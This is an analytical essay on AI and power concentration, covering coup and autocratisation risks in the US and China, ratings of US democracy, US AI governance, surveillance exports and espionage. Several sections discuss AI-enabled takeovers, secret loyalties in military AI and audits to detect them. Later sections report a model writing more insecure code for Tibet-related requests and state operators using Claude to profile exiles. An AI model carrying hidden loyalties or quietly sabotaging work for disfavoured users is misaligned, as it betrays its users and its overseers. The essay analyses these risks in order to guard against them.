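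Amodei has an interest in this ranking. According to Semafor, the essay calls for controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Ranking companies last also suits him as the head of Anthropic. His warning about democracies served Anthropic's business less well, since the Pentagon was a customer, but it supported his side of a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

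The ranking is reasonable as a measure of who already has the means and a record of repression. It is less helpful for judging change, because the Party, unlike an American executive, is already in power. It also treats the Party as a single actor, although the Party's own collective leadership is one of the likelier victims of an AI-enabled takeover in China.

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei's central demand is for democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He also wants them to move fast enough to stay ahead of those adversaries. These aims can conflict. Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to be the main reason an army would install autonomous weapons before deciding whom the weapons should obey. If the American government hurried to stay ahead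 of China, it could become easier to take over.

### Can AI replace soldiers and officials within a decade?

All of this depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people, which many experts doubt will happen soon. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful new methods take decades to spread through an economy, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and laws change slowly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Davidson and colleagues cite, the median forecast for human-level AI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition.

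The war in Ukraine gives the sceptics some support. Both sides have used drones on an enormous scale, yet they still need pilots, mechanics and infantry to hold ground. Anyone who seized the capital would also have to keep the country's power stations working and persuade or force millions of people to go to work. Davidson himself expects AI to learn political strategy later than coding or mathematics, because it can find out immediately whether a program works but may have to wait years to see the results of a political plan.

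Davidson and colleagues reply that many researchers and company leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, and that this is likely enough to justify preparing. Their forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development, so past technologies may be a poor guide. They also argue that a coup doesn't require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have often been enough.

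The last reply is only partly convincing. If ten soldiers could carry out a coup in Ghana without any AI, a shortage of loyal troops can't be what has prevented coups in Washington. It seems to matter more that American soldiers expect one another to refuse to join a coup. To change that, a president would need either enough machines to overcome the remaining soldiers or some way to convince them that he had already won. Either would take far more than replacing one unit with robots.

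The sceptics' argument is stronger against coups with robot soldiers than against autocratisation. A president or party leader who wants to monitor officials, draft orders and go after critics mostly needs office work, some of which AI can already do, and can keep using human police. Even if robot soldiers are thirty years away, such a leader could need noticeably fewer willing officials within ten years.

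### Which safeguards could work in each country

Davidson and colleagues want independent experts to audit AI systems for secret loyalties before governments rely on them. The US and Chinese governments should both want this, since neither wants an army that secretly obeys a company or a foreign power. Audits are therefore among the few safeguards that could also work in China. They would protect Xi from his suppliers, but a system that openly obeyed him would pass, so they would not protect other people from him.

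Buying AI from several suppliers would make a secret loyalty less dangerous. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down, and that each company could check the other's models. The United States has just enough leading developers for this. China has many more, which might make the engineering easier, but the Party has authority over all of them. After the dispute with Anthropic, a future US administration might choose only suppliers that had agreed never to refuse a lawful order, and let government lawyers decide what was lawful. To prevent this, Congress would have to require independent suppliers by law.

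They also propose that AI systems should obey the law ahead of any leader. In the United States, this would be hard to apply when the president and the courts disagree about what the law is. Davidson suggests having the AI predict what Supreme Court justices would decide if they acted reasonably and in good faith. That might work for a clearly illegal order, such as one to arrest the opposition in Congress. It would be riskier in a close case, because the people who trained the AI would be deciding in advance who wins a constitutional crisis. Filan pointed out another drawback, which is that perfectly law-abiding soldiers would have put down the illegal rebellion that founded the United States.

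In China, obeying the law mostly means obeying the Party, but the Party's own charter calls for collective leadership and forbids personality cults. A military AI that followed the charter literally might therefore require a vote before acting against members of the Politburo. Xi seems very unlikely to approve such a system, and his colleagues would take a great risk by proposing it.

Two other proposals suit the American system well. One is to give Congress, the courts, auditors and both parties access to AI as good as the president's, so that he couldn't outmanoeuvre them with better advice. This wouldn't require anyone to predict the form a coup would take, and it would be useful even if nobody ever attempted one. The other is to make sure that no single person can command enough military AI to seize power. Congress could, for example, leave some of the National Guard's AI systems under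 the governors and beyond the president's direct control. The president would fairly object that a divided army is slower in a war, but the limits need not apply to forces stationed abroad.

Some Americans have called for a single national AI project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to stay ahead of China, but it would be harder to make safe than several regulated companies. Davidson thinks a carefully designed project could be safer than the present situation, in which few rules restrict the companies or stop a president from demanding unrestricted models from them. He would still prefer several regulated companies, because anyone who gained control of a single project would control all of the country's most advanced AI.

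Outsiders can do little to prevent a takeover in China. American companies could refuse to sell their best AI to autocracies, or sell only versions that won't help a ruler remove his rivals, but Davidson expects this only to delay the danger until China has equally powerful AI of its own. The delay might be short, since Chinese models are about half a year behind. Davidson told AXRP that he sometimes finds the problem a bit hopeless, and that the best remaining option may be to encourage people who still have some power in autocracies to act before their leader does.

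Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders should support safeguards if they don't know who will be in a position to abuse AI. American politicians are in roughly that situation, since either party could lose the next election and leave the other in control of the AI. Xi is already in charge, so the argument gives him little reason to limit his own power. It applies better to the other members of the Politburo, who don't know which of them will rule after him or what that person will do to the rest.

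## How much depends on where US politics goes?

If one American party stopped expecting to lose elections, its politicians would have less reason to limit a president's use of AI, and the country would become easier to take over even if nobody's AI improved. American government can change a good deal within a few years, so analyzing AI's effects by labeling China an autocracy and the United States a democracy can mislead.

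Suppose an administration uses AI to pick out its critics for tax audits. An inspector general, a congressional committee and a court each have an independent, even chance of stopping the scheme, so it has a one in eight chance of surviving. If the administration uses the same software but only the court is still willing to act, the chance rises to one in two.

### What the ratings show

Three organisations that regularly rate American democracy rate it lower than they did in 2024. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, asks experts on each country to score features such as media censorship and election violence. It usually has five or more experts per question and combines their answers into indices. Its electoral index covers elections and the freedoms they depend on, and its liberal index adds checks on the executive and the rule of law. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026*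 (2026) awards up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. For Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 568 political scientists each gave the country a single mark out of 100.

| | 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.57 (end of 2025) |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.74 (end of 2025) |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 | 81 (for 2025) |
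| Bright Line Watch (0 to 100) | 67 (November) | 60 (July 2026) |

V-Dem recorded by far the largest fall. Its liberal index covers more than 25,000 country-years since 1789, and only 36 had a bigger one-year drop. The estimate's likely range is 0.51 to 0.62, and even the top of that range is well below 0.75.

Congress's checks on the president weakened most. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that V-Dem's score for how well the legislature constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The experts' scores imply that the Republican Congress had become unlikely to investigate misconduct by a Republican administration. Voters can change that in a single election, which makes it easier to repair than a captured court. Between 2023 and 2025, the score for freedom of expression also fell from 0.94 to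 0.73, and the score for civil rights and equality before the law fell from 0.94 to 0.82.

Freedom House lowered the US score by only three points, which it blames on legislative dysfunction, executive dominance, pressure on free expression and weaker safeguards against corruption. A fourth index, from the Economist Intelligence Unit, also fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10, according to a Pew Research Center comparison. Depending on the index, 2025 was either a modestly bad year for American democracy or the worst on record. V-Dem's liberal index probably fell so much further because it gives a lot of weight to checks on the executive.

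In Bright Line Watch's surveys of political scientists, the average rating of US democracy fell to 53 in April 2025 and has since recovered about half of the loss. In July 2026, 55 percent of respondents said the country had free and fair elections but only moderate checks on those in power, and 41 percent said it had unfair elections and weak checks.

### Do the experts exaggerate?

All of these ratings depend on somebody's judgement. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at indicators that are easier to observe, such as how well governing parties do in elections. They found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. One possible explanation for the lower ratings is that experts who keep reading that democracy is in trouble start to rate every country more harshly. Asking more experts wouldn't fix this, because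 if they all rate a country ten points too low, the average will be ten points too low as well.

Little and Meng argued that the existing evidence did not justify claims of a major global decline in democracy. They did not claim that democracy was healthy, and they accepted that leaders might have turned to subtler ways of undermining it that only someone judging the details would notice.

*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, a reply by researchers from Bright Line Watch, found that political scientists who had worked for V-Dem, or who were outspoken about American democracy on Twitter, were no more pessimistic than the others in their surveys. The researchers acknowledged that this wasn't a direct test. If the whole profession is too pessimistic, comparing its members with one another won't reveal it. Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, attributes the disagreement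 to the range of indicators each side uses. Researchers can count murdered journalists, for example, but not the stories that editors drop for fear of a lawsuit.

The criticism is weaker for the United States in 2025 than for the world in the 2010s, because some of what alarmed the experts is on the public record. Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders that year, compared with 49 laws passed by Congress, and note that Trump fired inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse, at 17 or more agencies. Whether so many orders are undemocratic is a matter of judgement. The experts' rating has also risen by seven points under Trump, so it doesn't simply reflect dislike of him. But Bright Line Watch finds that its own experts' forecasts tend to be too pessimistic. The evidence that checks on the president weakened in 2025 seems strong, but the size of the fall in V-Dem's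 score is less certain.

### The midterm elections of 2026

The governing party lost badly in the elections of 3 November 2026, which is the kind of evidence Little and Meng prefer. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress (Miller (2026), in *Balance of power latest*). Within days they had secured at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided, and were projected to hold 251 to 268 of the 435 House seats, according to CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026). Republicans were on track to lose all the seats they had hoped to gain by redrawing districts in several states.

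International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026) quotes Trump as saying he was "absolutely willing to accept those results". V-Dem's experts score elections only in election years, so their 2025 figures still relied on the 2024 vote. Staffan Lindberg, who founded the V-Dem Institute, had called the midterms "a critical test", and on the evidence so far, American elections passed it.

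From January 2027, Democrats will be able to investigate the administration and hold up appointments (Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026)). Their committees could demand to know which records ICE's targeting software draws on, or what the Pentagon's AI contracts allow. CBS reported that Trump had asked advisers whether Pete Hegseth should stay as defence secretary. The Senate would have to confirm any successor, and could first ask the nominee to rule out using AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

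Democrats will find it much harder to pass laws, because overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and they will have too few in both. The new majority will therefore be strongest where Trump needs something from it, such as money or a confirmation. If the outgoing Congress leaves Section 702 lapsed, Democrats could demand a warrant rule in return for restoring it. They would lose that leverage if the outgoing Congress renewed the law without a warrant rule.

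Oversight also takes time and political will. Adam Hamilton, the Democrat who won a Senate seat in Kansas, told CBS that he did "not want to spend the next two years in trials". Voters were angry mainly about living costs, tariffs and the war with Iran, so his party may put off scrutinizing AI contracts.

### Three readings of the same events

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way use the term "competitive authoritarianism" for a system in which the opposition can run and sometimes win, but the government uses the state to punish people who oppose it. In February 2025 they argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States was heading toward such a system. Nord and colleagues report that Levitsky now considers the country authoritarian in some form. People who share his view can cite the prosecutions of James Comey and of Letitia James, New York's attorney general, and the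 executive orders against law firms that had represented Trump's opponents. Even a firm that wins in court may turn away such clients afterward.

The midterms don't refute this reading, because competitive authoritarian governments can lose elections. Levitsky and Way put Malaysia in that category, and its ruling coalition lost an election in 2018 after six decades in power. But a governing party that loses Senate races in Kansas and Texas can't have tilted the election very far.

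Others think American institutions are holding. Four federal judges ruled that Trump's orders against law firms violated the constitution. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against his tariffs and rejected his attempts to end birthright citizenship for some children and to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. But a president who loses in court can often try another route. After the tariff ruling, Trump imposed a new 10 percent tariff under a different law.

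The administration believes it is making government more democratic. Trump argued in a February 2025 order that officials who wield executive power should answer to the president because the people elected him. Unelected officials do make rules that affect millions of people, and voters who dislike those rules can't vote the officials out. The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in Trump v. Slaughter (2026), which lets presidents dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress had designed to be independent. Nine in ten of Bright Line Watch's experts called the ruling a threat to democracy, but a president does have a harder time keeping his promises if he can't remove the people who run the government.

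This is a good argument for letting a president choose who carries out his policies, but a poor one for firing inspectors general, who help Congress and the public find out what he is doing. The public also elects Congress, yet the administration has cancelled spending that Congress approved.

AI makes this dispute more important because it could leave fewer officials who could refuse an order. Nord and colleagues cite estimates that more than 300,000 employees left the federal government in 2025, though it isn't clear how much of their work AI has taken over.

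Each reading seems partly right. Elections still work, the courts work slowly, and Congress is about to become a stronger check. The checks inside the executive branch have weakened most clearly, and they are the most likely to detect an agency's misuse of AI early.

### Who governs AI

Congress has not passed a law that broadly regulates AI (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Several bodies share the existing authority over AI.

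| Who | What they can do | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the White House accord | Review their own work and let outsiders review it | Leaves decisions with several companies, but they depend on the president's goodwill |
| The Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate federal agencies and advise the president | Gathers power in the executive |
| Congress | Pass laws, control spending, investigate | Spreads power, but only when it acts |
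| California | Since January 2026, make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Spreads power to state officials and to employees who report dangers |
| New York | From January 2027, impose similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Spreads power to a second state regulator |
| Illinois | Since 2008, let people sue companies that collect their face scans without consent | Spreads power to individuals |

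Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding" (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)), but no court can enforce it. Its outside reviews could help uncover a secret loyalty in a model, if the reviewers are free to look for one and publish what they find. A voluntary promise suits a president who likes to bargain with companies one at a time. A company can still fear that he will accuse it of breaking its promise, even if it has broken no law, and most of the signatories want government contracts.

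On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is also the Director of National Intelligence, so he both coordinates AI policy and oversees the agencies with the most to gain from AI surveillance. The other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), along with senior officials from the Pentagon, the federal personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission. Since the Slaughter ruling, which concerned that commission, the president can dismiss all of them except Vance.

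There are sensible reasons for this arrangement. Much of what the government knows about Chinese AI is secret, and Clayton can see it. The Force would also probably need a new law to license or ban models. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal government's role, which puts the deadline around 1 February 2027. If the report recommends limits on domestic surveillance, Clayton will be recommending them for the intelligence agencies he runs.

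The state laws spread power but leave a large gap, because California and New York wrote theirs mainly to prevent catastrophes such as biological weapons attacks and major cyberattacks, not to stop a president from misusing a model that works as intended. States also generally can't tell federal agencies how to operate, though they can restrict companies, their own police and their own records. Those restrictions can have effects beyond a state's borders. In a 2022 settlement under Illinois's law, Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police, agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide, and to the police in Illinois for five years.

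Trump wants fewer state rules on AI. He argues that slowing down could give Chinese companies an advantage and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, but Congress can. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Companies reasonably object to following fifty different sets of rules, and a federal law that replaced the state laws with equally strong duties would simplify matters without concentrating power. If it replaced them with the voluntary accord instead, the White House would be the main check on the companies, which would be one of the few checks on it.

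### If courts, states and elections constrain the president

On this path, the new Congress uses its leverage early in 2027. It restores Section 702 only with a warrant rule, and it makes agencies keep records of what they ask AI systems to do with Americans' data. Courts extend the Chatrie ruling to location data that the government buys. The administration complains but obeys, and Congress leaves the state laws in place.

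States also keep control of their voter lists. The Justice Department began demanding these lists in 2025 and sued states that refused. Checking them for ineligible voters is legitimate, but combining them with federal records would let officials use software to challenge voters on an enormous scale. If the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of the roughly 170 million registered voters, 1.7 million citizens would have to prove they were eligible. States run American elections, and International Business Times reported that Democrats were projected to hold most governorships from 2027, so a Republican administration would meet a lot of resistance.

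The Constitution bars Trump from winning a third term in 2028. On this path, his successor inherits useful AI systems, along with records of how agencies have used them and court orders that forbid some uses. Keeping these records and obeying the orders slows the government's decisions and may cause it to miss some criminals or spies it could otherwise have found.

### If they do not

The other path does not require anyone to cancel an election. In this scenario, the outgoing Congress renews Section 702 without a warrant requirement. When Democratic committees demand documents about AI systems, officials refuse, and the Justice Department declines to prosecute them. Before the midterms, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 63 percent chance that in 2027 or 2028 the department would decline a request from Congress or a court to bring such a prosecution. Congress can sue, but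 officials may be able to delay the case until after the next election.

On this path, courts still rule against the administration, but agencies switch to another legal authority and carry on, as Trump did with tariffs. Agencies also use AI to do the work of people who left, and buy it from suppliers that have agreed to allow any lawful use. Selective audits and investigations then take little effort. By 2028, opponents can still run for president, but their donors, lawyers and volunteers have more to fear than the other side's.

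The most important decision on either path is whether the executive obeys the courts, and defying a court order would do more than any other event to separate the two paths. Bright Line Watch compared forecasts of whether the president or another official would tell federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027 or 2028. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 45 percent, while adjusted expert forecasts and three AI forecasting systems ranged from 11 to 24 percent. All of these forecasts predate the midterms, and a president facing a hostile Congress might be more careful or might act alone more often.

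### After 2028

Bright Line Watch's experts expect the state of American democracy to depend heavily on the next presidential election. On average, they predict they would rate it at 72 in 2032 if a Democrat won, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement won, and 49 if a Trump-endorsed Republican won. That 23-point range is larger than the 14-point fall in the first months of Trump's second term.

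These predictions may put too much weight on who wins. A Democratic president would inherit the same AI systems and might find good reasons to keep them. New presidents are also likely to trust themselves with such tools more than they trusted their predecessors. President Obama kept the bulk collection of Americans' phone records that began under President Bush, and Congress ended it only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

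The best time for Congress to limit the use of AI may therefore be before the 2028 election. Democrats have a strong motive to limit Trump's power but can't override his veto. If a Democrat wins in 2028, the party might have enough votes but would have less reason to use them. In the year before the election, when either party could win, some Republicans might also want limits on the next president. Trump would have less to lose by signing limits that took effect in January 2029.

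## How does control at home change power abroad?

Control at home affects power abroad in several ways, and they don't all favour the same country. A warrant rule for American intelligence agencies might make them miss some leads on Chinese spies, but it might also make a German ministry more willing to buy American AI. East Germany watched its people as closely as almost any state ever has, and it placed a spy in the West German chancellor's office. But its economy fell far behind West Germany's, and it had little power outside the Soviet bloc.

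| Link | How it works | Who probably gains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and skill | AI replaces some police work but creates new costs | Neither country clearly | Weak |
| Exports | Companies that supply the police at home sell similar systems abroad | China, in sales more than in allies | Good on sales, weak on alliances |
| Intelligence | Dense surveillance exposes foreign spies and the people they meet | China | Good on the method, thin on results |
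| Influence | Censorship and surveillance at home make foreigners wary of a country's AI | Neither, and perhaps suppliers elsewhere | Fair on model behaviour, weak on buyers' choices |

### Money and skill

By official figures, China has often spent more on internal security than on its armed forces. Law cites a 2019 estimate that put internal security spending at 1.33 trillion yuan, more than the defence budget. Xinjiang researcher Adrian Zenz calculated that internal security spending was about 19 percent higher than the defence budget in 2017. People often take such figures as proof that the Party fears its own citizens more than foreign armies.

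The comparison between China's internal security spending and its official defence budget is weaker evidence than it looks. Internal security spending includes ordinary police, courts and prisons, while the official defence budget leaves out some military costs. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute puts China's military spending about a third higher than the official figure, which would make it larger than internal security spending. American state and local governments spent about $274 billion on police, courts and prisons in 2021, according to the Urban Institute. That is more in dollar terms than the 1.33 trillion yuan China spent on internal security, though Chinese wages are much lower. The American figure looks modest only because the US defence budget is far larger.

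AI would have to save China a lot of money on internal security to affect the military balance. Cutting the 2019 internal security bill by a tenth would have saved 133 billion yuan. The defence budget rose by about 120 billion yuan in 2025, so that saving would pay for roughly one year's normal growth.

AI can also make control at home more expensive. Zenz found that Xinjiang's security spending rose by 93 percent in 2017, the year of the leaked bulletin about the region's surveillance platform. Much of the money probably went on police posts, recruits and camps, but the platform gave officials more people to investigate and detain. *AI-tocracy* found that police elsewhere in China hired fewer officers after buying AI, so the effect on costs may depend on how many flagged people the government decides to pursue.

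Police contracts seem to help Chinese companies write more software, and skill at recognising people and vehicles on video is useful for military drones. But neither gives China advanced chips. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese army is still trying to get Nvidia's best chips because the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon lag behind. Mass surveillance would also use some of China's scarce computing power. At the volume assumed earlier, reading everyone's communications would take 14 trillion tokens a day, about a third of what the American company Fireworks processes.

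The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, sees a different Chinese advantage in data. The commission's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026) describes a drive to commercialise data that web scrapers can't reach, such as readings from industrial sensors. This data could help China build better robots, but it comes from factories rather than police files. Political control may even make such data harder to collect. Qazinform's *How China’s data strategy could reshape the AI race* notes the commission's finding that some private companies are reluctant to join state-led data markets. One plausible reason is that they don't want officials to see their records.

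### Who buys surveillance AI

The economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who also wrote *AI-tocracy*, studied the international trade in facial recognition in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They started with 1,300 sources on surveillance technology collected by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They added deals from company websites and news reports, and checked a financial database of 2,878 surveillance AI companies for more. They found 1,488 deals among the world's hundred largest economies between 2008 and 2021. China had 238 deals with 83 countries, and the United States had 211 with 57.

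Their first finding is that China specialises in surveillance AI. They compared exports of surveillance AI with exports of other advanced goods, such as robots and drones, adjusting for the size of each economy and the distance between them. China was about as likely as other exporters to sell those other goods to a given country, but its advantage was 47 percentage points larger for surveillance AI.

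They also found that China's sales of surveillance AI lean towards autocracies and weak democracies. Compared with China's trade in other advanced goods, these countries were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy the technology. For American exports, the difference was close to zero. Chinese aid doesn't explain the pattern, which hardly changed when the economists took aid into account.

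The third finding is that autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, which suggests that the unrest came first. This pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in purchases of other Chinese technology. The surveillance AI purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of elections and other institutions.

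That doesn't prove Chinese cameras made the buyers less democratic. A ruler who plans to harass the opposition may buy cameras as one of several steps, and might have bought them elsewhere if China hadn't sold them. The data also come mostly from public announcements, so they could miss American companies that prefer not to advertise sales to unpopular governments. But the main comparisons gave similar results when the economists left out American exports.

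The trade probably earns China little money. The median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million, though values are known for only about 5 percent of all deals. If all 238 deals had been that size, they would have brought in $5.4 billion over 14 years. A few very large contracts could raise the total a lot, but it would probably still be small compared with the more than $3 trillion of goods China exports each year.

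### Allies or customers?

A ruler who survives a year of protests with the help of Chinese technology has a reason to be grateful to Beijing. He may also depend on Chinese engineers for repairs and updates. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. If the report was right, Huawei gave those rulers help that would be hard to replace.

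But countries that buy Chinese surveillance systems can still change sides. Ecuador began installing a national network of Chinese-built cameras in 2011, under a president friendly to Beijing, and the cameras strengthened its police. In January 2021, under a different president, it agreed to keep Chinese companies out of its telecoms networks in return for an American government lender's help in repaying Chinese loans.

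None of the three findings on trade concerns foreign policy, and simply comparing buyers with non-buyers would be misleading anyway, because governments that are already friendly to Beijing are more likely to buy from it. China may have the most influence over a buyer whose leader expects to fall without Chinese help. China would lose that influence if the leader fell, and the successor might resent China for having helped to keep the leader in power.

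American companies sell surveillance technology to autocracies too, including Kuwait. They also sold it to China, and in 2025 the Associated Press reported that American companies had played a large part in designing and building China's surveillance system over several decades. The companies said they had followed the law. If the report is right, some of their products went into a system that now endangers American spies.

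### Spying in a country full of cameras

A spy who recruits a foreign official has to enter the country under a false identity and meet the official secretly, many times. Dense surveillance makes both harder. Border officers can compare the spy's face and fingerprints with those from an earlier visit under another name. Street cameras and phone records can show who the spy met, and leaving a phone at the hotel may itself look odd.

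The worst danger for a spy is that surveillance records last. A human surveillance team has to suspect him before a meeting in order to watch it. But if the police identify him three years later, software can search old footage for everyone who came near him more than once. One mistake can therefore expose sources who had been safe for years.

Criminals have already shown that surveillance can endanger people who help foreign officials. In 2025 the US Justice Department's inspector general described a 2018 case in which a hacker working for a Mexican drug cartel tracked an FBI official through his phone and Mexico City's street cameras. The cartel used the information to intimidate potential witnesses and informers, and killed some of them. China's security services have far more cameras and records than the cartel had.

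Without modern AI, China did great damage to the CIA's network of sources, killing or imprisoning 18 to 20 of them between 2010 and 2012, according to The New York Times. American officials disagreed over whether to blame a traitor or a breach of the agency's secret communications. In 2023, CIA director William Burns said the agency had made progress in rebuilding its network. So human spying in China is still possible, though outsiders can't tell how much of it succeeds.

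Chinese spies in the United States face a less complete surveillance system, because no single authority can search all the cameras and records. American openness also makes many secrets easier to reach, since a Chinese intelligence officer can meet academics and businesspeople without arousing suspicion. The United States can make up for some of this disadvantage with satellites, intercepted communications and hacking. These methods often show what China's army is doing, but they may not reveal what Xi intends to do with it.

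Xi's purges give frightened officials a reason to talk to the Americans, but surveillance makes doing so more dangerous. RAND's warning about single points of failure also applies to espionage, because China gives foreign hackers a better target when it joins its records into larger databases. An American agency that broke into a database of officials' movements could learn a lot about the Chinese leadership without meeting a source.

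### Data about Americans

The skill police use to combine records at home can also help China spy abroad. American prosecutors have charged Chinese hackers with stealing personal data from Anthem, a health insurer, and Equifax, a credit agency. Hackers linked to China also took U.S. government personnel records on about 22 million people, including forms that listed foreign contacts, debts and drug use. A spy service could combine these records to find an official who needs money or a supposed diplomat with an unusual career.

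The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, has a chapter on this subject titled "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize". It treats data as both an economic asset and "ammunition". The commission's August brief had left two parts of the strategy for the annual report: stealing foreign data by hacking, and storing encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* repeats a warning that combined data about Americans allows espionage, coercion and influence operations "with unprecedented precision".

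Thefts of American data are well documented, but it is harder to see how China benefits from them. In *Machine Overmatch*, Ruiz (2026) argues that China could gain an advantage by fusing data into usable models faster than an opponent can respond. Her example is Salt Typhoon, a hacking group allegedly aligned with China that broke into American telecoms networks. Records from those networks could show which offices talk to each other and where a network is weak, before any crisis begins. She notes that Chinese law obliges companies and citizens to support intelligence work, while American agencies face tighter legal limits on collecting and keeping data. But she calls the change an evolution, and says traditional spying remains central to the Ministry of State Security.

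Her argument about speed seems sound for a specific question, such as who maintains a particular power station, but it is less convincing for predicting what Americans would do in a war over Taiwan. Chinese analysts could know a great deal about Americans and still misread them if they had to fit their conclusions to Xi's beliefs.

According to the first part of Gertz's account, the commission also finds that the purges have concentrated military authority in China more than at any time since Mao, while the army has kept moving towards being ready to invade Taiwan in 2027. Xi now has fewer generals to persuade and fewer to warn him, so he might act faster in a crisis or start a war he would lose, and China's neighbours have reason to fear both.

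Congress created the commission to look for risks to national security, so its reports focus on threats from China. The China analyst Denis Simon, quoted by the Chinese news site Guancha, says Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policymaking rather than a neutral fact-finder. The Standard's *HK govt slams US commission report over national security smears* (2026) reports that the Hong Kong government rejected the commission's annual report as biased. The commission's evidence on hacking is still fairly strong, because courts, companies and other governments have documented many of the same operations. Its judgements about Beijing's overall plan depend more on interpretation.

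### Profiling exiles with an American model

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state operators had used its AI model, Claude, against people abroad. According to a summary of the findings by Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), the operators were based in China and used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 to write files on individuals, investigative "clue reports" and daily summaries of events.

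The operators' targets included senior Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan government in exile, and followers of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The operators collected birth dates, immigration dates and social media accounts, as well as floor plans and photographs of religious buildings. Anthropic separately reported that people linked to Chinese police and state security had used Claude to target organisers of events commemorating the Tiananmen massacre.

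Surveillance of exiles is the clearest case of China using its domestic policing methods abroad. A police officer in Xinjiang can send someone to a suspect's door, but an officer who wants to watch a Tibetan campaigner in London has to rely mostly on what he can find online. AI can help by reading the campaigner's posts in several languages and turning them into a report. An exile who learns of the monitoring may stop speaking in public to protect relatives in China.

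Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's evidence, and the company has an interest in showing that China is dangerous and that Anthropic catches misuse. Its claims would be stronger if another organisation had examined the same accounts and reached the same conclusion. But OpenAI earlier reported that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents, which makes the general pattern more believable.

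The operation also shows an American advantage. By using Claude, the operators let Anthropic, an American company, see what they requested and whom they were targeting. They could probably have written similar files with a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers, without Anthropic seeing anything. Banning the operators therefore does little to protect their targets, but each operator who chooses an American model gives the company that made it a chance to warn the targets.

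### Chinese models abroad

People outside China increasingly use Chinese models by choice. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60 percent of its American traffic, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A congressional report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot.

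Chinese AI models can carry Chinese political filtering abroad. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. When the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, the Chinese models refused more often and gave more inaccurate answers, though the gap was smaller in English than in Chinese.

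A user who asks about Tiananmen may notice a refusal and look elsewhere, but is less likely to notice when an answer leaves out one side of a dispute over Taiwan. Such omissions could matter in countries where school software or news apps are built on a cheap Chinese model. No public study has yet shown that using these models makes people abroad more favourable to Beijing, and someone who uses one through Cursor to fix a program may never ask it a political question.

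The filtering can also make the product worse. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code. About 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws when the request contained no politically sensitive terms. The figure rose to 27 percent when the request said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental result of political training than deliberate sabotage. Either way, an engineer in Tibet's exile community would have good reason to avoid the model.

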